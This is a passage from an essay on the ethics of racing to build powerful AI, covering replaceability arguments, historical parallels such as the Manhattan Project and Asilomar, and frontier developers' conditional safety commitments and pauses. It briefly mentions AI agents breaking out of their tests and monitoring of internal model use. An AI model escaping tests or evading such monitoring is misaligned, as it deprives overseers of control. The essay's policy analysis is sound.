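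If three AI companies were racing and any one would cause a disaster alone, Parfit's rule would apply to all three. None of them could excuse itself by saying the others would have caused the disaster anyway, just as neither gunman can use the other as an excuse.

Another of Parfit's cases offers more support to a careful developer. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thought that Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. A company might compare itself to Y, because its rivals have already made the danger unavoidable and it is saving whoever it can. But unlike Y, who can't undo the poison, AI companies can still change what they build. They also can't all be right if each one claims that it is Y and its rivals are X.

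Suppose only two companies were developing a technology, and each truthfully said it would stop if it saw the other stop. Either could then end the race by stopping first, so neither could excuse itself by saying the other would have built the technology anyway. With more companies, the rest might continue after one stopped, so the excuse would be stronger.

In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind and decided that people never need to consider what they do together, because only individuals make decisions. On this view, each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe about the others. If two gunmen aim at the same victim and one thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will miss, he adds an expected tenth of a death by firing. If he were certain that the other would hit, this reasoning would give him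 no reason to hold his fire. AI developers are never that certain about their rivals, so even on Parfit's later view they have to estimate how much difference they make.

Theorists of complicity think people can share the blame for a wrong without making a difference to it. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, regardless of how much their own part adds. He gives the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which no single airman had much effect on the firestorm. Kutz's argument applies well to a researcher who knowingly helps a company train a dangerous model, but less well to rival companies, because they are competing and have no common plan. Parfit's 1984 rule doesn't require a common plan, so it is the better argument against them.

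### Is the replacement ever exact?

George would be filling an existing post, so if he takes it, the more zealous chemist can't. A new AI company leaves its less careful rivals in business and gives them another competitor to worry about.

A safety-focused developer may also attract money and talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried that AI could destroy humanity, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He probably would not have given the money to a careless developer. Some researchers who joined for the sake of safety might otherwise not have worked on frontier models at all.

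Even an ordinary job applicant is hard to replace exactly. A company that can't hire its first choice may get someone slower, or leave the post empty for months. If good researchers are scarce, it might have hired its second choice as well, in which case the first choice adds a whole person's work by accepting.

### How much speed can a careful company add?

A careful company that joins the race can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on how much it speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. Suppose that without this company, the first very powerful system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra year of safety research beforehand would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. The company becomes one of four that are equally likely to finish first, and its system would be half as risky as the others.

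If the entrant changed nothing else, it would lower the average risk by an eighth, to 17.5%. But if it also brings every company's arrival date forward by *t* years, the risk is

20% × (1 − 1/8) / 0.9^*t*

If the entrant brings the dates forward by one year, the risk is 19.4%, so its entry still helps slightly. At two years the risk rises to 21.6%, and the world would have been safer without the entrant. The break-even point is about 15 months, or about 18 months if we include the lives that earlier cures would save, on the same assumptions as for the 1,000 researchers.

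The break-even point depends heavily on how useful the lost time would have been:

| Share of the risk that a year of safety research removes | How much sooner AI can arrive before the entrant does net harm |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 25% | 5 to 6 months |

A company with great faith in safety research should therefore worry especially about speeding up its rivals, unless its own research makes up for the lost time. The company can also do more good if others copy it, which is the hope behind a race to the top. If its example made each of the other three systems a tenth less risky, the break-even point in the middle row would rise from 15 months to about 25.

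This calculation assumes that only the first system matters. If each company could cause its own disaster, a new company would add danger even if it didn't speed up the others. Three companies with a 7% risk each have a 19.6% chance of at least one disaster. A fourth with a 3.5% risk raises that chance to 22.4%. To offset the risk it adds, the fourth company would have to persuade the other three to cut their risks from 7% to about 5.9% each.

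### When others don't do their share

The replaceability argument often comes with a complaint about fairness. A developer may feel it shouldn't have to be careful, or at least not very careful, while its rivals are careless. In *Taking up the slack*, David Miller (2013) asks what people owe when a group shares a responsibility, each member knows their fair share, and some refuse to do theirs.

Suppose three companies with equal amounts of compute should each spend 20% of it on safety research, but two spend only 5%. To make up the shortfall, the third would have to spend 50%. Consequentialists would tell it to keep increasing its share as long as that did more good than harm. Liam Murphy rejects this in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). According to a review of the book, he thinks a principle of helping others should not demand more of people who comply than it would if everyone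 complied. That would leave the third company's share at 20%. Miller reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks responsibility for the shortfall stays with those who caused it.

This seems too lenient when lives are at stake. If two adults see two children drowning and one adult walks away, most people would expect the other to save both children if that was reasonably safe. Horton argues in *Fairness and Fair Shares* that it is unfair to make people do more because others won't do their part, while Murphy denies that this is unfair in the usual sense of the word. But even if it is unfair, the rescuer's complaint is against the adult who left, and the second child still needs help. Similarly, a careful company can fairly complain about its rivals, but that complaint doesn't justify skipping extra safety research that would protect people.

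None of these philosophers suggests that people may do less than their share because others do less than theirs. Murphy's and Miller's arguments don't support a company cutting its safety spending to 5% because its rivals spend 5%.

The argument from fairness works better for a company that only does safety research than for one that also trains the dangerous models. A company that trains them would lose much more by stopping if its rivals continued than if they all stopped, so it might use Murphy's limit to argue that nobody can demand so large a sacrifice. But Murphy's principle is about helping people, and a developer that stops building a dangerous system is ending a danger that it created itself. A factory that poisons a river can't justify continuing on the ground that stopping would cost less if its competitors stopped too.

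### A secret that one laboratory could break

Physicists faced similar choices over the atomic bomb. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that if splitting uranium released extra neutrons, a bomb might be possible. Fearing that Germany would build one, he asked physicists in other countries not to publish their results on the subject. His colleagues in New York, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, agreed to hold back their papers.

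Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because news of related American work had already reached the press. His group published, and then the Americans did too. In April, two days after *Nature* published the French group's estimate of the number of neutrons, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a powerful new explosive.

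One unwilling laboratory was enough to defeat everyone else's restraint, which supports part of the replaceability argument. But Joliot-Curie's decision did make a difference, and people who act on the belief that a secret will come out anyway can cause it to come out. Szilard's American colleagues had been willing to wait, and they published only because the French wouldn't join them.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, once the war had given physicists a stronger reason to cooperate. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists got a less favorable result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set them back. Biologists also voluntarily paused some genetic experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975.

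### Leaving when the reason has gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was also coming to believe that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. He describes this in a 1985 essay, excerpted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*.

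Rotblat stayed on the Manhattan Project for some months because, as he says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their own project long before, and he resigned. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail.

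Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. Rotblat recalled that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat's departure probably didn't delay the bomb, and he couldn't influence his colleagues at the time because an intelligence chief made him promise not to discuss his reasons. His case is better evidence that people can justify work by pointing to a rival and then continue it after the rival has dropped out. An AI developer that says it must move fast because of China should therefore say what evidence about China would make it slow down, and keep looking for that evidence.

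Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation. He thought the main task was to prevent such situations, since people tend to abandon their moral ideas once a war begins.

### Hinton's excuse and recent resignations

Hinton was probably right that somebody else would have done his work eventually. Several researchers independently discovered backpropagation, the training method he helped make famous in 1986. But few scientists kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, and Hinton trained some of the people who later built the industry, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Without him, the same technology might have arrived some years later. "Somebody else would have done it" leaves out the most important question, which is whether people would have used that extra time well.

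In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching model training there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that neither company is acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. Two colleagues who lead safety teams, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what he said but stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marks said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

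Coxon's decision to leave and his colleagues' decision to stay may both make sense. Replacing a researcher who makes models more capable with someone slightly worse slows a company down slightly, while doing the same with a safety researcher makes its models slightly more dangerous. But safety staff who stay can make a company look more careful than it is, so they need some way to tell whether it is acting on their work.

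A resignation can matter more for the publicity it attracts than for the labor the developer loses. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them, which made it easier for people who left later to speak. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned the same spring and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost a safety researcher to a competitor.

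Employees have much more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might quit unless it brought him back. The board agreed within days. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of those employees, but not all of them. Employees could use the same power to insist on a safety test.

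## What does a developer owe, and what can it achieve, if its rivals do not slow down?

Employees can press a company to hold back, and a company can also bind itself in advance. Frontier developers do this with if-then commitments, promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its filters reliably block requests for that help. That promise is hardest to keep when a rival releases an equally capable model without the filters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written clauses about careless rivals, but the clauses set out quite different responses.

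### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same promise.

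The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception in a footnote, which said that if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

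Anthropic also relaxed some of the detailed rules as they became harder to meet. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend on such people. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that can change its own rules will usually find a sensible reason to relax a rule that is about to become a burden.

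The promise to pause came under similar strain in early 2026. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a company is close to having to pause, and Anthropic seems to have been getting close. The timing doesn't prove, however, that the company rewrote its policy to avoid pausing.

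Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan made a shorter version of this argument when he objected to stopping alone.

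Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic says that any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that nobody will be able to steal it, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse it, and that it has no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and published risk reports. These are mostly commitments to make an effort rather than to achieve the results it recommends for the industry, so a company could carry out the whole plan and still be unable to show that its model was safe.

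### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, partly fills this gap with three conditional promises. They appear in Appendix A under the title "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Two of the promises apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. METR's estimate of a doubling, mostly due to AI, suggests that Anthropic is at or near this second threshold. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This was partly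 a technical correction, but it also narrowed when the promises about rivals apply.

The clause "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. This is close to what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a company can be as careful as its lead allows. Lifland similarly recommends that, if China refuses to negotiate, the United States develop AI as slowly as it can without losing.

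"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a close race among careful companies. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of safety, and must delay until it can. This keeps Anthropic from being the one company that makes a cautious industry less safe, but the duty no longer applies if even one of those competitors is careless.

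Under "General upleveling", Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and would take no more resources to adopt than the competitor needed. For instance, if OpenAI found a much better way to detect agents that break out of their tests, and it took few resources, Anthropic would have to try to catch up, but would not necessarily have to delay anything while it did so.

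None of these clauses requires Anthropic to wait if the race is close and at least one rival is careless. People worry about that case most, and it seems to be the present one. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence of a lasting lead. Pachocki says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough, so it is just as hard to believe that every rival has contained the risk.

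Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, including such a race, and its current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it goes ahead partly because others pose a similar danger anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board must approve the decision, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of the board's members. These requirements make it harder for one executive to continue quietly, but they don't set a limit on acceptable risk.

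### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

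In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to be worked out case by case.

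This is the only promise discussed here that asks a company to give up the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a runner-up that kept the promise would give the leader the largest possible lead, which the leader could use to work on safety. But the promise works only if the runner-up admits that it is behind and that the leader deserves its help. By 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind both claimed to be careful and were at least close to OpenAI, which was still competing with both. OpenAI could say that neither had pulled clearly ahead, and companies that hide their best models can keep saying so for a long time.

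In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry. It said that these would benefit society much less if only some developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. Google DeepMind was honest to give this warning, but it said little about how careless others would have to be before it dropped safeguards, or which ones it would drop.

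| Policy | What the company looks for | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A clear lead, or proof that all close rivals are careful | It must delay until it can argue that its models are safe enough |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful project close to AGI | It must stop competing and help |
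| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar safeguards | It may not adopt some of its own |

Anthropic and OpenAI also have opposite rules for when they don't know how careful a rival is. Suppose a secretive rival is about to finish a powerful model and nobody knows how well the rival has tested it. Anthropic has no duty to delay without strong evidence that the rival is careful, whereas OpenAI has to keep its safeguards in place unless it can confirm that the rival is careless. OpenAI's rule is stricter on this point, though OpenAI can also rewrite it.

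### Which duties depend on rivals?

A careless rival weakens some reasons for caution much more than others. A person who wants help with a pathogen will look for the capable model with the weakest filters. If a rival already gives that help freely, another company's filters protect fewer people. OpenAI's exception and Google DeepMind's point about safeguards that work only if everyone has them both make some sense in this case.

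The argument that there is little point in being careful alone doesn't apply to the risk of a company losing control of its own models. Suppose three developers each independently have a 5% chance of a disaster of this kind. The chance of at least one disaster is then 14.3%. If one developer accepts the argument and lets its own risk rise to 10%, the other two still have a 5% chance each, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to 18.8%.

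A developer owes the public the same care in controlling its own models whether or not its rivals take that care. If it can't make the risk acceptable, that is a reason to stop. Anthropic responds that the industry would be more dangerous without it. That may be true, but it justifies continuing only if Anthropic reduces the danger from its rivals by more than the danger it adds, which is the same test a new company would have to meet to justify entering the race.

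A developer's duty to be candid doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. If a company says only that it is safer than its competitors, the public can't tell whether any of them is safe. Disclosing the risk barely slows a developer down, so competition is a poor excuse for not doing it.

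### Can a conditional promise hold?

There is a good case for making promises that depend on what rivals do. A company that expects to break an unconditional promise under pressure would do better to make a smaller one it can keep. Conditional promises also suit a stag hunt, in which each company is willing to hold back if the others do. If every company published the same condition and could check that the others had met it, all of them could be careful without losing ground to the rest.

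The argument against a promise to match other companies' precautions is that it adds little when they are all careful and stops binding once one is careless, which is just when the public needs it. Breaking the old promise to pause would at least have embarrassed Anthropic, and employees, reporters and lawmakers could have used that embarrassment to put pressure on the company. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If developers' promises shape the law, weakening one could also lower what lawmakers think they can reasonably demand.

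The effect of conditional promises depends largely on where the companies start. Suppose three companies each promise to test new models for eight weeks if the other two do, and otherwise test for two. If all three start at eight weeks, each has a reason to stay there, but if they all start at two, each can keep its promise forever without testing for longer.

High standards are also easier to lose than to restore. If one of three companies cuts its tests to two weeks, the other two are no longer obliged to test for eight weeks and may follow. If one company then returns to eight weeks, neither of the others has to join it, because each can still cite the other's shorter tests. Two companies would have to raise their standards voluntarily and keep them there before the third was obliged to follow. With ten companies, nine would have to do so.

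The result would be better if each company instead promised to test for eight weeks whenever at least one rival did. A single careful company could then bring the other two up to eight weeks. If one company lapsed, the other two would still be bound by the promise, because each could see the other testing. But companies have a reason to avoid this wording, since it would oblige them to hold back while one rival raced ahead.

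Conditional promises can fail even among well-meaning companies if one of them is secretive. Suppose three companies each promise to test for eight weeks, provided there is strong evidence that the others are doing the same. If all three do so but one won't let anyone check, the other two are free to cut their testing to two weeks. A developer that wants conditional promises to work should therefore let outsiders verify its own precautions first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in such demonstrations, and its use of embedded evaluators is a practical way to provide them.

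### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. The longest was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called the delay "substantial" in a race where Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, and said Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

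Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

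The training delay and the release pause have different effects, though some news reports treated them as the same thing. A pause in release costs Anthropic sales and protects the public from misuse, but it needn't slow research. It could even speed research up if Anthropic moved chips from serving customers to running experiments. Limits on internal use do more to slow recursive self-improvement, because they keep the company from using its best models to build the next ones.

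Staffing may matter as much as any of the delays. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Appendix A doesn't appear to have required any of this, since Anthropic had neither a secure lead nor proof that its rivals were careful. Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than its policy required, but it could do less next time without breaking a promise.

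Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Still, companies that say their shareholders would never tolerate a six-week delay now have to explain why Anthropic's shareholders tolerated one.

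### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The group uses a simulation in which people, AI systems and computing power all contribute to AI research, and AI contributes more as it improves. Forecasters can run it with and without a delay, under many assumptions about how fast AI improves, and compare the dates at which AI reaches a given level. The results range very widely around the median. The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic postponed only one training run and continued the rest of its research. When the run starts in January, the company can use any better methods it has found by then.

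Getting a new model six weeks late may set research back by only a few days. If the new model would make Anthropic's research 10% faster, researchers would do about 46 days of work at the old pace in six weeks with it, and 42 without it. The delay would therefore set them back about four days. A loss of two to three days corresponds to a model that speeds up research by 5% to 8%. If the model would speed up research by 50%, the same delay would set them back two weeks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the next model speeds up research.

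The 14-day wait sounds like a smaller step but could have a larger effect, because it applies to every new model instead of one. In Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, two outside researchers ran the AI Futures Project's model for a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI). Together with the group's own median estimates, their results look like this:

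| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows with each milestone because a late model delays its successor. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the delay grows more slowly than it otherwise would. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he called generous. A company that applied it only to major new models would lose less time.

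Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Even if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the resulting delay of 37 days would be about a tenth of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide the time he wants.

The worldwide delay could be even smaller, because if OpenAI is level with Anthropic and doesn't slow down, it could reach dangerous capabilities on the original date. Gan found that one lab's near-halt achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would, and Anthropic has not come close to halting.

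### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of two to three days measures lost speed, but slowing down was not Anthropic's main stated purpose. The company wanted six weeks to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment before training began. If that work prevents a theft, it will have been worth doing even if the model is no later than planned. But six weeks in which the company learned nothing would be worth very little, so outsiders should ask what had improved by January as well as how long the company waited.

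The estimate for the training delay also leaves out the staff that Anthropic moved. Suppose the teams that build its models had 1,000 people and 100 of them moved to safety work for a year. If research output rises with the square root of labor, as in Cotra's calculation, the teams' work on better methods would slow by about 5%. Methods account for half of progress in that calculation, so after a year the company would be about nine days behind, more than three times the estimated effect of the training delay.

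Lifland thinks even a short wait is useful practice for this kind of pacing. Anthropic will have to decide which models are new enough to need a wait, stop its researchers and their AI agents from using them early, and let evaluators check that none of them did. A government that later wanted a 60-day rule could learn from those decisions. The precedent could also do harm if companies and lawmakers came to see two weeks as a normal amount of caution.

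The largest possible benefit is that rivals might hold back too. In the stag hunt with a 20% chance of losing control, a developer did better to hold back once it was more than 44% sure that its rival would. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic is really willing to hold back, and that a willing company would announce steps like these 60% of the time. If a company determined to race would make the same announcement 30% of the time, hearing it should raise OpenAI's estimate to 57%, and OpenAI would then do better to hold back. If a racing company would make it 55% of the time, the estimate rises only to 42%, which is still below the threshold.

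How much a rival should infer from these steps therefore depends on how much a company that only wants to look careful would lose by taking them. A training delay that sets a company back by two or three days does little to slow it down, so it is also a weak signal. Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity. Nolan reports that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared earlier in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Moving senior staff off capability research is harder to explain as publicity, because those people could have helped the company stay ahead.

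Anthropic also sends a signal by staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company induces others to join two races when it races to superintelligence to lead a race to the top. He also thinks that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals may copy Anthropic's speed more closely than its two-week wait, especially since new models are much easier for them to see than an internal delay is to check.

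There are early signs that developers will cooperate by sharing information, though not yet by slowing down. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how its pretraining loss had fallen over time, and proposed that each lab adopt limits based partly on such measurements. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but cautioned that the measure misses what models learn in later training. Companies rarely share such data, and each can now see a little more of what the other is doing. It would be a much stronger sign if OpenAI postponed a training run of its own, or adopted a waiting period and let outside evaluators check it.

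## What would let rivals slow down together?

Rival scientists have paused dangerous work together before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and nobody knew how risky it was. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumors, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Berg had already shelved his own experiment, which would have put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

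As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, made similar precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

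Several things made this pause fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Most depended on public grants, so a funder could cut off money to anyone who broke the pause. Nobody was selling products made this way yet, so a scientist who waited lost some publications but not a business. Berg and his colleagues had called for the conference when they asked for the pause, so everyone knew roughly when it would end and what they had to settle first.

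Frontier AI developers are also few, but they have little else in common with those laboratories. Their money comes from investors and customers who expect growth. The biologists could continue their other research, whereas an AI company would be suspending the work its business depends on. Nobody has agreed on what a developer would have to show before a pause could end. Even the biologists found their rules harder to keep when they were competing. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The researchers destroyed the results and started again with approved material.

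### Pausing when a test finds a danger

Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments that worried them in advance. AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, tie a pause to test results. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
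2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or an auditor notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet certain safety thresholds.

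If rivals also have to stop when a developer reports a danger, that developer loses less ground than it would by stopping alone. But a developer that has let people download a similar model can't fully comply, because it can't take back the copies.

The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement with one another. They could all hire the same auditor, which would test their models and alert every developer when a model failed. A law could also require the tests and the pauses. The penalty for cheating would range from bad publicity to a lawsuit for breach of contract or a fine. Companies could catch cheats by letting employees report skipped tests to a trusted outsider, or by letting an auditor read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

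Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to start a pause, and which other models count as similar. The danger threshold is hard to set because every alarm stops several companies. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and companies would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% per test lowers the yearly chance to 18%, but a less sensitive test is also more likely to miss a dangerous model.

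### An offer, a standards body and a letter

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as its closest rivals verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing better options for coordination with governments, researchers and other companies.

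Some people doubted that anyone would take up the offer. Scientific American quoted one skeptic who said "Elon Musk would never slow down", and noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale days earlier. Musk did welcome Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, though that doesn't show he would stop a training run.

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would start by testing models and could take on more later. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms under federal oversight and is funded by them. The AI body would decide which benchmark scores make a model count as frontier, whatever country it came from. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a developer would have to pass them to offer a frontier model in the United States, so a foreign company that refused would lose its American customers.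 The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the situation were serious enough, but Hassabis doesn't say what finding would justify one. Because the tests would come just before release, they would miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

Later that month, employees of the frontier developers appealed to the American government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace across the whole frontier. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

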